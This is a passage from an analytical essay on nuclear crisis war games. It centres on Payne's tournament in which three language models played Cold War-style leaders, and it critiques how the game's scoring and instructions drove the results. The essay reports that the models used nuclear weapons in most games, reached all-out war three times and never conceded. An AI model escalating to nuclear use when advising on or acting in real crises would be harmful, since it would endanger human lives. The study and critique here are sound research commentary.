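Suppose a rational Chinese leader took these results as the true odds, valued keeping part of Taiwan at 0 and nuclear war at −100, and considered a return to the starting point as bad as defeat. That leader would use nuclear weapons only if defeat were at least half as bad as nuclear war. Either the seven teams thought defeat was that bad, or they expected the Americans to be more restrained than they were.

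Players can also misread each other. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation that he helped to organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A game like Intelligence Rising could easily miss this sort of error, because Westerners who play China may share their opponents' assumptions.

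### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used language models instead of human players. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

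In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its rival would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. Both sides acted at the same time. Nuclear-level actions, which started with hinting at nuclear use, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more extreme. Only the side whose action had escalated this way knew it was an accident.

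At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats against cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war. In one of these cases, it had ordered strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. No model used any of the eight options for making a concession or withdrawing, even when it was losing badly.

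Deadlines made a large difference. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory would win. Half of those 12 ended well before the deadline because one side won outright. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against other models, and it used nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its games. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two out of six with one, partly because it wrongly treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness.

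This result fits both prospect theory and rational choice. Prospect theory predicts that a leader will gamble to avoid a nearly certain loss, and in an earlier paper Payne had found signs of it in language models' choices. A rational player about to lose everything would also gamble if nuclear war carried no extra penalty.

### Payne's comparison with strategic theory

Payne compares the games with several theories of how nuclear powers behave. The models often reasoned about how to make threats believable, as Schelling would have expected, and Gemini tried to seem unpredictable. But threats rarely worked. The rival de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and the figure fell to 18 per cent once one side had used a nuclear weapon.

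Being believed didn't prevent fighting either. When Claude played itself, both sides had a reputation for meaning what they said, yet the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. In Powell's brinkmanship model, knowing the rival's resolve prevents a crisis, but only because the less resolute side gives way, which none of Payne's models did.

Some games tested power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a rising state approaches the strength of a dominant one. In all of them, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. Payne sees this as strong support for the theory. However, the declining power's instructions included warnings that backing down would bring challenges around the world and that defeat would signal "terminal decline". A model that repeated this reasoning may only have been following its instructions.

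The scoring also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. Threats against cities had their full effect only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. The rules counted all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so a side that was about to lose could attack alone and win. The models received the results every turn, but not the numbers behind these rules. In one scenario, the instructions also included warnings that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

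So the 95 per cent figure reflects the game as much as the models. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrains people, or that people might be less restrained than history implies if they ever faced enough pressure. A third possibility is that the models were playing to win. Repeating the tournament with a heavy penalty for any nuclear use would help to show which explanation is right. Payne also acknowledges that each deadline came with its own story, so their effects cannot be separated.

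In another experiment, League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, gave AI players a bitter border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, and the players avoided war in two runs. Two runs are too few to contradict Payne, but they suggest that putting language models in charge doesn't automatically lead to nuclear escalation.

Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested. He wrote that some follow-up work was under way, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the tournament with the newer models. GPT-5.2's behavior varied so much from one kind of game to another that its successors could easily behave differently from all three.

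Even a perfect test of language models would not show how closely they resemble national leaders. The models learned from human writing, including much Cold War strategy, so they may reproduce what strategists wrote about nuclear war better than what presidents did when they faced it. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

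### Options and beliefs, not probabilities

Human players have an advantage over language models as stand-ins for a president because they are human too. But they risk nothing, like the politicians who answered hypothetical questions in experiments on prospect theory. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Players may be too willing to start a war because they can't die in it. However, they also can't go to prison for losing, and Goemans found that leaders who could be imprisoned for losing have more reason to gamble. The same game could therefore overstate how aggressive a secure leader would be and understate how aggressive a desperate one would be.

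League and Dawson add in War on the Rocks that games give players a strong bias towards action, which real governments don't share. A real leader can ask for another report and wait, but players want to act because they have set aside time for a crisis. Players' backgrounds and moods also affect what they do, and even a well-funded team couldn't run enough games to control for all of this.

Defenders of war games mostly accept these limits but argue that critics want the wrong thing from the games. The report on the Taiwan games warns that nobody can infer the probability of nuclear use from its results. Even if those 12 games had been a fair sample of real crises, nuclear use in seven of them would be consistent with an underlying rate anywhere between about 28 and 85 per cent. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that much of a game's value lies in learning how and why players make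 their decisions, which makes the discussion afterwards important. Players bring professional habits and beliefs to a game that might never come up in an interview. *"Day After" AGI Games* presents RAND's own games as a way to anticipate risks and test strategies.

This is a good defence as long as people who cite the games stick to it. The Taiwan games are useful because they produced four American responses to Chinese nuclear use, and a planner in Beijing who had counted on one of them would learn from the other three. Two Moonshots is useful because it identified a belief that seems to accompany impatience. Neither result depends on how often any outcome occurred.

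Designers could also learn more about causes from games if they changed one thing at a time, as CSIS did with the level of a rival's AI. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising think attacks become much more likely when nothing guarantees the loser's autonomy. They could test this by including a guarantee in a random half of their games and comparing how often the side in second place attacks with and without it. The comparison wouldn't give the odds of a real war, but it would show whether losing players believe the guarantee.
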